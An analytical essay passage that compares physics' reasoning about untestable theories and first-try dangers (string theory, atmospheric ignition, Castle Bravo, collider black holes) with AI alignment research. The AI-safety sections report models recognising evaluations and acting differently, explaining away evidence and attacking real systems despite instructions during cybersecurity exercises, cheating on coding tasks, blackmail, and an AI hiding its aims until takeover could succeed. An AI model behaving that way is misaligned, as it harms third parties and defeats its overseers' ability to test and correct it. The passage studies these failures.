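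Developers cannot train a model directly on a task that people cannot evaluate, so they would have to use a proxy, a related task with known answers. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A natural proxy is to predict how models score on existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, a model could become excellent at predicting the scores without learning anything useful about honesty. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the proxy is no better than the evaluation behind it. The same applies to most stand-in experiments. For example, a method that raises a student's score on science questions helps with superintelligence only if that score is evidence about the judgements people will need.

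Combining many such results is risky too. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and its being false would make every study miss the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about 10%. AI researchers with the same training are particularly likely to share such assumptions.

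One good way to test the plan is to have non-experts supervise an AI system on tasks that only experts can judge, and then have experts check the outcome. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using finished research projects whose results are too recent for the model to have seen. Both methods provide right answers for tasks that require judgement. Carlsmith's plan seems a reasonable place to start, but less of the research may be checkable than he hopes.

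### When the subject recognises the experiment

Unlike a cold gas, an AI model may behave differently when it is being studied, because it can often work out that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, experimenters will see misbehaviour in 2% of tests. If a later version recognises 99% but is otherwise unchanged, they will see misbehaviour in 0.2% and might conclude that the model has become ten times safer.

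In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but the institute said it could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic had at first assumed that the models believed what they wrote when they said they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

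To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic restarted them from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself in the original incident but carried on in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

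A separate incident happened in July 2026, when UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

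In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, editing the model's notes to add evidence that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The added evidence made the model more likely to say, when asked separately, that an attack would do harm, but did not make it attack less often. Even when the notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would hurt real people, though for some the result depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

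Because the replays are simulations, a model that concludes it is in one is correct. Anthropic found that its newer models did severe harm in about 30% of reruns of one exercise, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, and they did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. The replays cannot show whether these models would behave better in a real system or would wrongly conclude that it was also simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

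The newest Claude model in the UK replay never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy. They recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it knows the situation isn't real. This is sensible, since the July incident showed that a model can say this and be wrong. Good conduct in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well because it suspects a test.

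### What could link weak systems to strong ones

Physicists have a universality argument for using a fluid in place of a black hole, though they dispute its strength. Alignment researchers have no such argument for applying results from present models to superhuman ones. They run experiments that resemble the problem and hope the resemblance is close enough.

The work on oversight suggests how one might argue that results from present AI extend to superhuman systems. In the model used by Engels and colleagues, if Guards and Houdinis gained equally from general ability, only the gap between them would matter. Results with a 400-point gap between two present models would then hold for a 400-point gap between a person and a superhuman system. In all four games, however, the two sides gained unequally. A law could still carry over if a few measured numbers, such as the two rates of improvement,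 stayed the same at higher levels of ability.

In a mathematical model by Yao and colleagues, the student's success depends on how well pre-training has prepared it and how biased its supervisor is. The region in which weak labels help does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. If something similar is true of real language models, researchers could measure those quantities in a stronger model and predict whether weak supervision would work. However, their experiments also show the ability appearing abruptly, so a smooth trend in weaker models would not exclude an abrupt change later.

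Researchers can test such proposals in a way that is impossible for black holes. They can fit a law to older models, predict the results for a new generation, and run the experiment. Several successful predictions in a row, across companies and training methods, would be like finding Hawking radiation in several materials, except that each new generation would also be a little closer to a superhuman system.

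Mathematics would permit a more direct test, because AI systems already surpass human experts in parts of it. Experimenters could ask mathematicians, rather than weak models standing in for them, to judge AI-written proofs, some of them subtly wrong. Proof-checking software would then show how often the mathematicians were fooled. If a law fitted to pairs of AI models predicted how well the mathematicians did, that would be the first real evidence that such laws hold above the human level, at least for questions with a definite answer.

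The biggest obstacle is that models can recognise tests. This ability seems, if anything, to grow with capability, so a law fitted to weaker models could fail because stronger ones respond differently to the experiment. Physicists can ignore a fluid's atoms at long wavelengths, but AI researchers would have to measure test recognition and include it in the law. They could not rely on models' written reasoning to measure it, because models do not always mention that they suspect a test.

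## How much confidence a theory can earn without tests

Nobody has tested string theory, but many physicists who work on it think it is probably right. Physicists in other fields are much more doubtful. The philosopher Richard Dawid tried to explain this difference in a 2013 book. He argued that string theorists rely on non-empirical assessment, which means raising or lowering confidence in a theory based on types of evidence other than tests of its predictions, and that physicists had long used such evidence without much discussion.

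Dawid does not accept everything that physicists find persuasive. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), he rejects a theory's beauty and a prominent physicist's gut feeling, because both are vague and neither is an observation about the world. He accepts three arguments:

- Scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem, and have not found one.
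- Scientists developed the theory to solve one problem, and it unexpectedly explains others as well.
- Similar theories in the same field have usually turned out right when somebody could test them.

Gauge symmetry is an example of unexpected explanation. Physicists introduced it to fix a technical problem with infinities in their calculations, and it then gave them a framework for explaining the known elementary particles (Wolf 2023, *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*).

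According to Dawid, all three arguments support the same hypothesis, that very few possible theories fit the data. If few exist, a search for others will probably fail, each theory will have to solve many problems, and the theories scientists find will often pass their tests. The scarcity of alternatives also makes the theory they already have more likely to be viable, which for Dawid means that its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect in a given regime.

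### What a failed search is worth

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, put the first argument in mathematical form. A simple version needs only two numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that no rival theory exists. A rival must satisfy the same constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions. If there is none, the search is certain to fail. If there is one, let *q* be the probability that scientists miss it. After a failed search, the probability that no rival exists is

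*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*].

Suppose the probability *p* that a theory has no rival is 0.2. If scientists would miss an existing rival 60% of the time, a failed search raises *p* to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.48), or 0.29. If they would miss it only 10% of the time, *p* rises to 0.71.

Confidence in the theory itself rises less, because a theory without rivals can still be wrong. If the theory is 90% likely to be viable when it has no rival and 30% likely when it has one, its overall probability of being viable starts at 42%. The poor search raises that probability to 48%, and the good one raises it to 73%.

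Dawid and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a failed search for rivals to a theory raises the probability that the theory is viable. One condition is that having more rivals never makes it harder to find one. The result holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many rivals, as long as they are not certain of it. The theorem does not determine how much the probability rises.

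A failed search for rival theories is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that no rival exists. They also think it equally likely that scientists have a 60% chance of missing a rival that does exist and that they have a 10% chance. After the search fails, the probability that no rival exists rises to 42%, and the probability that scientists had the higher chance of missing one rises from 50% to 71%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may raise the probability that the problem is too hard more than it raises the probability of the theory.

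Dawid therefore thinks none of the three arguments is worth much alone. Combining them helps because if scientists often overlooked rival theories, the ones they had accepted for lack of an alternative would often have failed their tests, and a good record would be hard to explain. His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which gives elementary particles their mass. Almost all particle physicists trusted it before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012, though they left open details such as whether the boson has parts.

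The arguments do not favour every theory with enthusiastic supporters. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid applied them to modified Newtonian dynamics, a 1983 proposal that explains the rotation of galaxies by changing the laws of motion instead of assuming unseen dark matter. They concluded that the claim that it has no alternatives relies on conditions irrelevant to whether it is true, and that its unexpected successes are weak evidence for it because a known alternative exists.

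Wolf reaches a mixed verdict on cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first instants. Inflation explains several puzzles it was not designed to solve, but rival theories remain viable. Wolf also thinks the record of earlier physics gives inflation little support, because established theories do not need it to be consistent. The Higgs mechanism had this kind of support because, without it or something similar, the calculated probabilities for certain particle collisions would have exceeded one at energies the Large Hadron Collider could reach.

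### How strong can the support be?

Carlo Rovelli accepts that physicists have always used non-empirical arguments. Einstein, for example, trusted general relativity before anyone had measured the bending of starlight by the Sun. But in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), Rovelli distinguishes preliminary appraisal, which helps physicists decide what to work on, from validation, which makes a theory reliable enough for other people to depend on. We trust our lives to Newtonian mechanics whenever we cross a bridge, but no sensible person would trust their life to a prediction of string theory.

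Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "confirm." In Bayesian philosophy, evidence confirms a theory if it makes the theory any more probable, but most physicists use the word for evidence that settles the matter. Dawid replies that he never meant the stronger sense. He says that no field of science has ever had a case of conclusive non-empirical confirmation, and he expects none in physics. The two therefore agree that string theory needs tests, but disagree about whether its supporters may call it probable in the meantime.

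Rovelli reports that the string theorist Joe Polchinski put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%. If *p* is 0.2, a failed search for rivals would justify this figure only if physicists had less than a 0.4% chance of missing a rival that existed, and even then only if the absence of rivals guaranteed that string theory was right. Rovelli also lists predictions by string theorists that experiments contradicted, including supersymmetric particles within reach of the Large Hadron Collider. The failure to find these particles does not refute string theory, which does not strictly require them at those energies, but it should lower confidence in the theory because finding them would have raised it. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid concedes that string theorists in the late 1990s were too optimistic about completing the theory, but he thinks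 the arguments for it look no weaker than they did 25 years ago.

Another critic, Tushar Menon, doubts that the formal argument can show anything important, because a rise in probability may be negligible (*On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, 2018). If *p* is 0.001, finding no rival in a search that would miss one only 10% of the time raises it to just 1%. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021) that a successful research field can plausibly start from much better odds. This reply makes the first argument depend on the field's record, so objections to using that record are especially important.

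Chall's 2018 objection, which Wolf summarises, is that any successor to the standard model of particle physics has to reproduce that model's successful predictions, so string theory should not get further credit for them. Dawid answers that the relevant evidence is how often physicists have been right when they relied on certain principles and found no alternatives. He says they often have been, and neither the standard model nor string theory predicts this. Dawid is right that this is separate evidence, but it is difficult to measure. Daniele Oriti, who works on quantum gravity, observes in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that one would need to know how often this kind of reasoning failed as well as how often it worked, and to show that it was the main reason physicists trusted each theory.

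### Who searched for rivals, and how hard?

Oriti mainly objects that the first argument's premise, that there is no alternative, is never quite true. Quantum gravity has many rival approaches, and a physicist can say there is no alternative only after excluding most of them, either by definition or because they are underdeveloped. Requiring a theory to unify all the forces, for example, excludes some at once. Rovelli similarly points out that supporters of loop quantum gravity also call their theory the only game in town, given their own assumptions. The uniqueness proofs for string amplitudes have the same weakness, since they exclude only rivals that satisfy their premises.

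Oriti also worries that if physicists treat a lack of rivals as support for the leading theory, they may put less effort into developing rivals, and the lack will continue. He recommends developing as many alternatives as possible, especially where experiments are scarce. He cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who found that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later turned out to fit the same evidence. This suggests that *q* has often been large.

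In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), Dawid argues that his approach gives physicists a reason to pursue rival programmes. The formula supports him, because *q* is small only if people seriously try to build rivals. But it also supports Oriti's doubts about the present case, because far more physicists have worked on string theory than on the alternatives. The failure to complete an alternative is therefore weaker evidence than the length of the search suggests.

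### Expert opinion against proof

Mathematics offers a way to check untested expert beliefs, because a proof can settle a question that specialists have had opinions about for decades. AI systems settled several such questions in 2026.

One conjecture concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that OpenAI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. This refutes the hypothesis and a stronger version about longer conditions.

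The hypothesis was that no much faster method existed, and the main evidence was that nobody had found one. In that respect it resembled a theory without rivals. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, published notes from two years earlier. His first reason for believing several claims of this kind was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The hypothesis also seemed to explain a lot. For example, it implied that nobody could find a group of *k* mutual acquaintances in a large network much faster than by checking every group of that size. The stronger version implied that the standard way of counting the edits between two texts was close to the fastest possible.

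These explanations were less independent than they looked. Each one traced the failure to solve some problem faster back to the failure to solve 3-SAT faster. When the hypothesis proved false, they all lost their support. The deductions from it are still valid, but faster methods for those problems may or may not exist.

The refutation makes no practical difference. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm behind the refutation's main result is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large. Experience with 3-SAT on real computers was therefore a good guide to problems of practical size, but it gave almost no evidence about how the difficulty grows as inputs become arbitrarily large.

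Experts made the opposite mistake about matrix multiplication. The ordinary way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ operations. Researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. It could not go below 2 because the answer contains *n*² numbers. OpenAI's AI reduced it to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that it cannot go lower. Papers had calculated how fast other algorithms would run if the exponent were 2, but faster matrix multiplication cannot give them those speeds.

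In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch says he had thought 2.37117, the record exponent in August, was too ugly to be the final answer, while 2.25 was pretty enough. He was right, but 2 is prettier still, which illustrates why Dawid does not trust beauty. Gasarch had expected either a further improvement or a period without one that would make 2.25 look final, and it never occurred to him that anyone would prove that it was.

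Experts did better on other questions. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, and in November 2026 mathematicians using AI proved the hypothesis. That month an AI system also proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which specialists had largely expected to be true. It implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

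| Question | What most experts expected | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential time hypothesis | True | False |
| Exponent of matrix multiplication | 2 | 9/4 |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | True |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | True | True |
| VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP | Different | Different |
| Unique games conjecture | No consensus | True |

Where there was a prevailing expectation, experts were right three times out of five. This does not mean that they are right 60% of the time, because the questions were not a random sample but famous problems that AI happened to be able to solve. On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have been given more than 3,700.

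If experts' wrong beliefs are easier to settle than their right ones, the solved problems will make experts look less reliable than they are. Suppose experts are right about 900 conjectures out of 1,000, and AI settles 5% of those they are right about but 20% of those they are wrong about. It then settles 45 in their favour and 20 against them, so 31% of the results contradict the experts, although they are wrong about only 10% of the conjectures. This bias is plausible because a single fast algorithm refutes a claim that none exists, while proving the claim requires ruling out every possible algorithm. In fields where proofs are easier to find than counterexamples, the solved problems could instead make experts look more reliable than they are.

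Experts also misjudged how soon the answers would come. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of the strong version of the exponential time hypothesis or of the unique games conjecture, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them in the near future. His caution about the first was justified, and ten years is arguably not the near future. He was further off about AI. In 2022 he thought that a system able to fill in the details of his own informal proofs was a long way off. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next. He still expects P versus NP to need techniques that AI will not find on its own. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem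 whose solutions they can quickly check.)

These results suggest that even when human experts have searched for a long time and failed, there is a substantial chance that they missed something. If AI systems also searched and failed, that would be stronger evidence that there is nothing to find. Both points apply less directly to physics, because nobody can check whether a theory of quantum gravity is right as quickly as a computer can check a proposed algorithm or proof.

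### Can anyone test a prediction of doom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals very different from ours and would kill everyone in pursuing them. Dawid's three arguments give this claim limited support. Nobody has found a reliable way to align a superintelligence, but relatively few people have looked, and not for long, so they could easily have missed one. The idea that training produces unintended goals has explained some later observations, but other theories explain them too.

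The record of similar theories depends on which ones count as similar. Optimists point to cars and aircraft, which became safer as engineers corrected faults, while pessimists point to what happened to other species when humans became more capable than them. Wolf's test helps neither side, because no established theory would become inconsistent if a superintelligence turned out friendly or hostile.

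Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, make a more basic complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They accept that nobody can reasonably demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they call a theory of how AI learns "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems.

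Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, models that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that became antisemitic. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is all recognisably human, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly behaviour as weak evidence because developers trained the models to behave that way. The same reasoning would justify suspicion of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since that is compatible with a plot to poison everyone.

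The comparison is weaker than it seems. We trust the colleague because countless people have shared food and very few of them poisoned it, but we have no such record for superintelligent machines. The lack of a record does not make the hostile theory likely either.

Whether an observation supports a theory depends on what a rival theory predicts. If both predict that a trained chatbot will be friendly, its friendliness cannot help us choose between them. Suppose that incidents like those on the list were 90% likely under the alien-drives theory and 60% likely under its rival. Seeing them would multiply the odds in favour of alien drives by 1.5. The probabilities of seeing no such incidents would be 10% and 40%, so their absence would have divided the odds by four. If Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as support for their theory, they must accept that good behaviour in the same tests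 would have counted against it.

The same rule applies to their critics. Barnett and colleagues say that models "became dramatically more controllable" between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and take this as evidence that developers can make AI safe by fixing problems as they appear. A generation of models that was harder to control would then be evidence against that view. Their theory of human drives also needs sharper limits, because models learn from human writing, which records almost every kind of conduct from charity to genocide. A theory that expects human-like behaviour excludes very little unless it specifies which kinds and how often.

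Barnett and colleagues make a more definite claim: developers get what they train for. They argue that evolution could shape human motives only indirectly, through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network. What a model learns should therefore follow closely from its training, much as children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest usually come to condemn it too. Even this claim is hard to test. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader against the developers. An optimist could say that the model had learned exactly what training rewarded, and a pessimist could say that the developers had not got what they wanted. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result cannot favor either theory unless each side commits to a prediction beforehand.

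Both sides could do this now. The table gives forecasts that follow fairly naturally from each view.

| What researchers could measure | If training produces alien drives | If developers get what they train for |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in situations unlike those in training | Departs further from trained behaviour as models improve | Stays close to trained behaviour |
| Effect of training away one kind of misconduct | Other kinds appear in its place | Related kinds become rarer too |
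| Nature of the remaining misconduct | Increasingly strange, with no clear source in the training | Traceable to human examples or to what the grader rewarded |

Suppose researchers measure how often models misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Optimists give a 70% probability that the rate will fall with each new generation, and pessimists give 40%. Each fall would multiply the odds in the optimists' favour by 1.75, and five in a row by about 16. Each rise would halve them. The researchers would have to use situations that the models do not recognise as tests.

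Such forecasts would still concern systems weaker than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could get every forecast wrong and still maintain that the step to superintelligence is different, because developers will get only one try at a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long series of intermediate systems. The two sides could also make forecasts on this point, such as how much more capable each generation will be than the last and whether developers will still be able to correct models that have begun to resist correction.

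## Safety arguments made before the first trial

Physicists faced a version of the one-try problem long before AI researchers did. Sometimes the first observation of a new regime could cause a disaster, so someone has to decide whether to go ahead based on a calculation. Physicists did this before the first atomic explosion and again before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider. Between those two events, they got a calculation about a hydrogen bomb badly wrong.

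### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller asked his colleagues on the American bomb project whether an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from each fusion could make neighbouring nuclei fuse, and the reaction might spread around the world. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, calculations had shown that no nuclear bomb could produce the necessary conditions. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller summarised the calculations in a report in 1946, a year after the first test.

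A nuclear fire in air can spread only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain comes from pairs of nitrogen nuclei, which release about 17 million electronvolts (MeV) when they fuse. The main loss comes from X-rays, which electrons emit when nuclei deflect them. Both rates grow with the square of the air's density, so density cancels out of their ratio, which depends on temperature. Konopinski and colleagues called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and the fire goes out if it stays above one.

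They found that the ratio stayed above one at every temperature, even though they had assumed nitrogen reacts far more readily than seemed likely. It fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 10¹¹ kelvin. The inside of a fission bomb is around a thousand times cooler. Reaching 10¹¹ kelvin would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and at that size the electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with light.

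The three physicists nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, watched the first test in July 1945. The flash was so long and bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### The reaction that nobody counted

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got about 15. Some 40% of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron. This tritium provided extra fuel, and the extra neutrons split more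 of the bomb's uranium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

Both calculations relied on many methods from the same laboratory, but they had different aims. Konopinski and colleagues wanted an upper limit, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger, whereas the bomb's designers wanted their best estimate. An upper limit is a safer argument, but it can also fail if the calculation omits something. If an overlooked reaction had multiplied the energy gain in air by 2.5, the ratio by which Castle Bravo exceeded its prediction, the safety factor at 10¹¹ kelvin would have been 0.64 instead of 1.6. The world would still have been safe because no bomb came near that temperature, so the temperature gap gave better protection than the narrow margin in the energy balance.

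### Experiments that nature has already run

Before the Large Hadron Collider started, some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. The collider could create black holes only if gravity becomes strong at far lower energies than physicists usually suppose, as it does in some theories with extra dimensions of space. Even then, Hawking radiation should make such a hole evaporate almost instantly. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole, so in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano assumed that the holes do not evaporate and asked what a stable one would do.

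The safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. When a proton of energy *E* hits a proton at rest, the energy available for making new particles is about √(2*Emc*²), where *m* is the proton's mass. To match the collider's design energy of 14 TeV (1.4 × 10¹³ electronvolts), *E* has to be about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. More than 10²² cosmic rays above this energy have struck the Earth since it formed, producing roughly as many collisions as a hundred thousand complete runs of the collider.

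The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is not quite enough to show that a collider is safe. A black hole from a cosmic-ray collision would be moving at nearly the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge, it could pass through the Earth in a twentieth of a second. Head-on collisions between a collider's two beams would leave some black holes moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

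Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. In some of the theories, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to damage it. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers observe and know to be very old. The argument depends on assumptions about how cosmic rays reach these stars and how black holes grow inside them, but not on a theory of quantum gravity.

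Cosmic rays that can match a collider's collisions become rarer as colliders become more powerful. To match a 100 TeV collider, a cosmic ray needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts, and such rays are several thousand times rarer than those that match the Large Hadron Collider. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the safety analysis for such a machine with additional astronomical evidence and excluded stable black holes that carry an electric charge.

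### Allowing for a flawed argument

Physicists have published no figure for the probability of a black-hole disaster at the collider, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Nobody can really be that confident that nothing will go wrong, because people make mistakes in calculations far more often than once in 10⁴⁰ times.

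Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or someone might have slipped in the arithmetic. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

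A safety argument might put the risk of disaster at 10⁻⁴⁰, but that figure applies only if the argument is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-million risk of disaster in that case, the possibility of a flaw adds 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, which is 10³¹ times the calculated figure. For a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive, a risk of 10⁻⁹ amounts to an average of eight deaths, whereas 10⁻⁴⁰ amounts to practically none. Refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻⁵⁰ would barely change the total risk.

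A second argument with different premises would help much more. If it also had one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance of both being flawed would be one in a million, which would bring the total down to 10⁻¹². The collider had something like this, because Hawking evaporation and the survival of dense stars depend on different parts of physics. The Castle Bravo designers had one estimate, and all of it depended on the same list of reactions.

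The risk in the flawed case is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it is the risk people would assign if they had never heard the argument. A sceptic could also use the formula to forbid almost anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome and a flaw in every reassurance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, hardly applies to AI, where the probabilities people propose are far from tiny. The paper compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned before its last launch in 1986 that cold weather might make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. They had no large statistical trials either, but their managers still had to choose between launching and waiting.

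The correction matters for AI even when the probabilities are not extreme. A company might calculate a risk of one in 100,000 from its new model, assuming that the model will behave in use as it did in tests. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, perhaps because the model recognised the tests, and the risk in that case is 5%, then the total risk is about 0.5%, or 500 times the company's figure. Alignment researchers also have no counterpart to the old white dwarfs, because there are no natural examples of superintelligence that they could examine.

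### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI systems into those too weak to kill everyone and those strong enough to do so. Developers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but the resulting methods have to work on the first strong one. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair once it has left. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software reported thrust in imperial units and another was written to use metric ones. NASA had decades of experience with probes by then, and it could build another after losing one.

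Barnett and colleagues reply that developers will find the faults in each of many intermediate systems and correct them in the next. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train their systems, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold back a system when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

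Both sides can accept that some system will be the first that could take control. They disagree about whether there is a sharp boundary beyond which people can no longer correct their mistakes, and whether experience from before that boundary still applies after it.

The boundary could be sharp even if ability grew smoothly. An AI that wanted power but would act only when it expected to succeed, like the model in Steinhardt's thought experiment, would behave well in every generation until its chances were good enough. However, a predecessor that judged its chances badly might try too early and fail, which would warn everyone. If each of ten generations had an independent 20% chance of making a premature attempt that people noticed, the chance of at least one warning would be 89%. But if all ten had the same training and therefore the same judgement, the chance could be close to 20%.

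The boundary also depends on what other AI systems exist. A system that could overpower the defences of 2026 might fail against defenders with AI systems nearly as strong. This supports the reply from iteration, provided those other systems work for their owners and don't share the fault people are trying to correct.

### When smaller steps reduce the risk

If developers cannot avoid untested conditions, they could at least take smaller steps between checks. Whether this reduces the total risk depends on which side is right in the same disagreement about the boundary.

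Developers could make an advance in one large step, with a 10% risk of disaster, or in ten equal steps. If the danger comes from predicting a smooth trend too far ahead, the error of a straight-line prediction grows roughly as the square of the distance. If the risk grows the same way, each small step has a risk of 0.1%, and all ten together about 1%. But if the danger is a hidden boundary, the chance of crossing it in any step is proportional to the step's length, so each step has a risk of about 1% and the total is still about 10%. In that case, smaller steps help only if developers can detect the boundary before they cross it.

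Enrico Fermi's team had the equivalent of a detector when they started the first nuclear reactor, the 57-layer uranium pile that Steinhardt mentions, in Chicago in December 1942. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Below *k* = 1, a pile multiplies the neutrons supplied to it by 1/(1 − *k*), which is ten at *k* = 0.9 and a hundred at *k* = 0.99. Fermi had a control rod pulled out a little at a time. At each stop he predicted where the neutron count would level off and compared his prediction with the instrument readings. From the rising count, he could tell how close the pile was to a self-sustaining reaction. When the pile went slightly past *k* = 1, the count took about two minutes to double, because some neutrons emerge only seconds after a nucleus splits, so the team had plenty of time to push the rod back in.

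Fermi could move the control rod by small, known amounts, measure how close the reactor was to a self-sustaining chain reaction, and reverse a step that went too far. In late 2026, AI companies began to propose their own measurements and waiting times.

### Limits measured by perplexity

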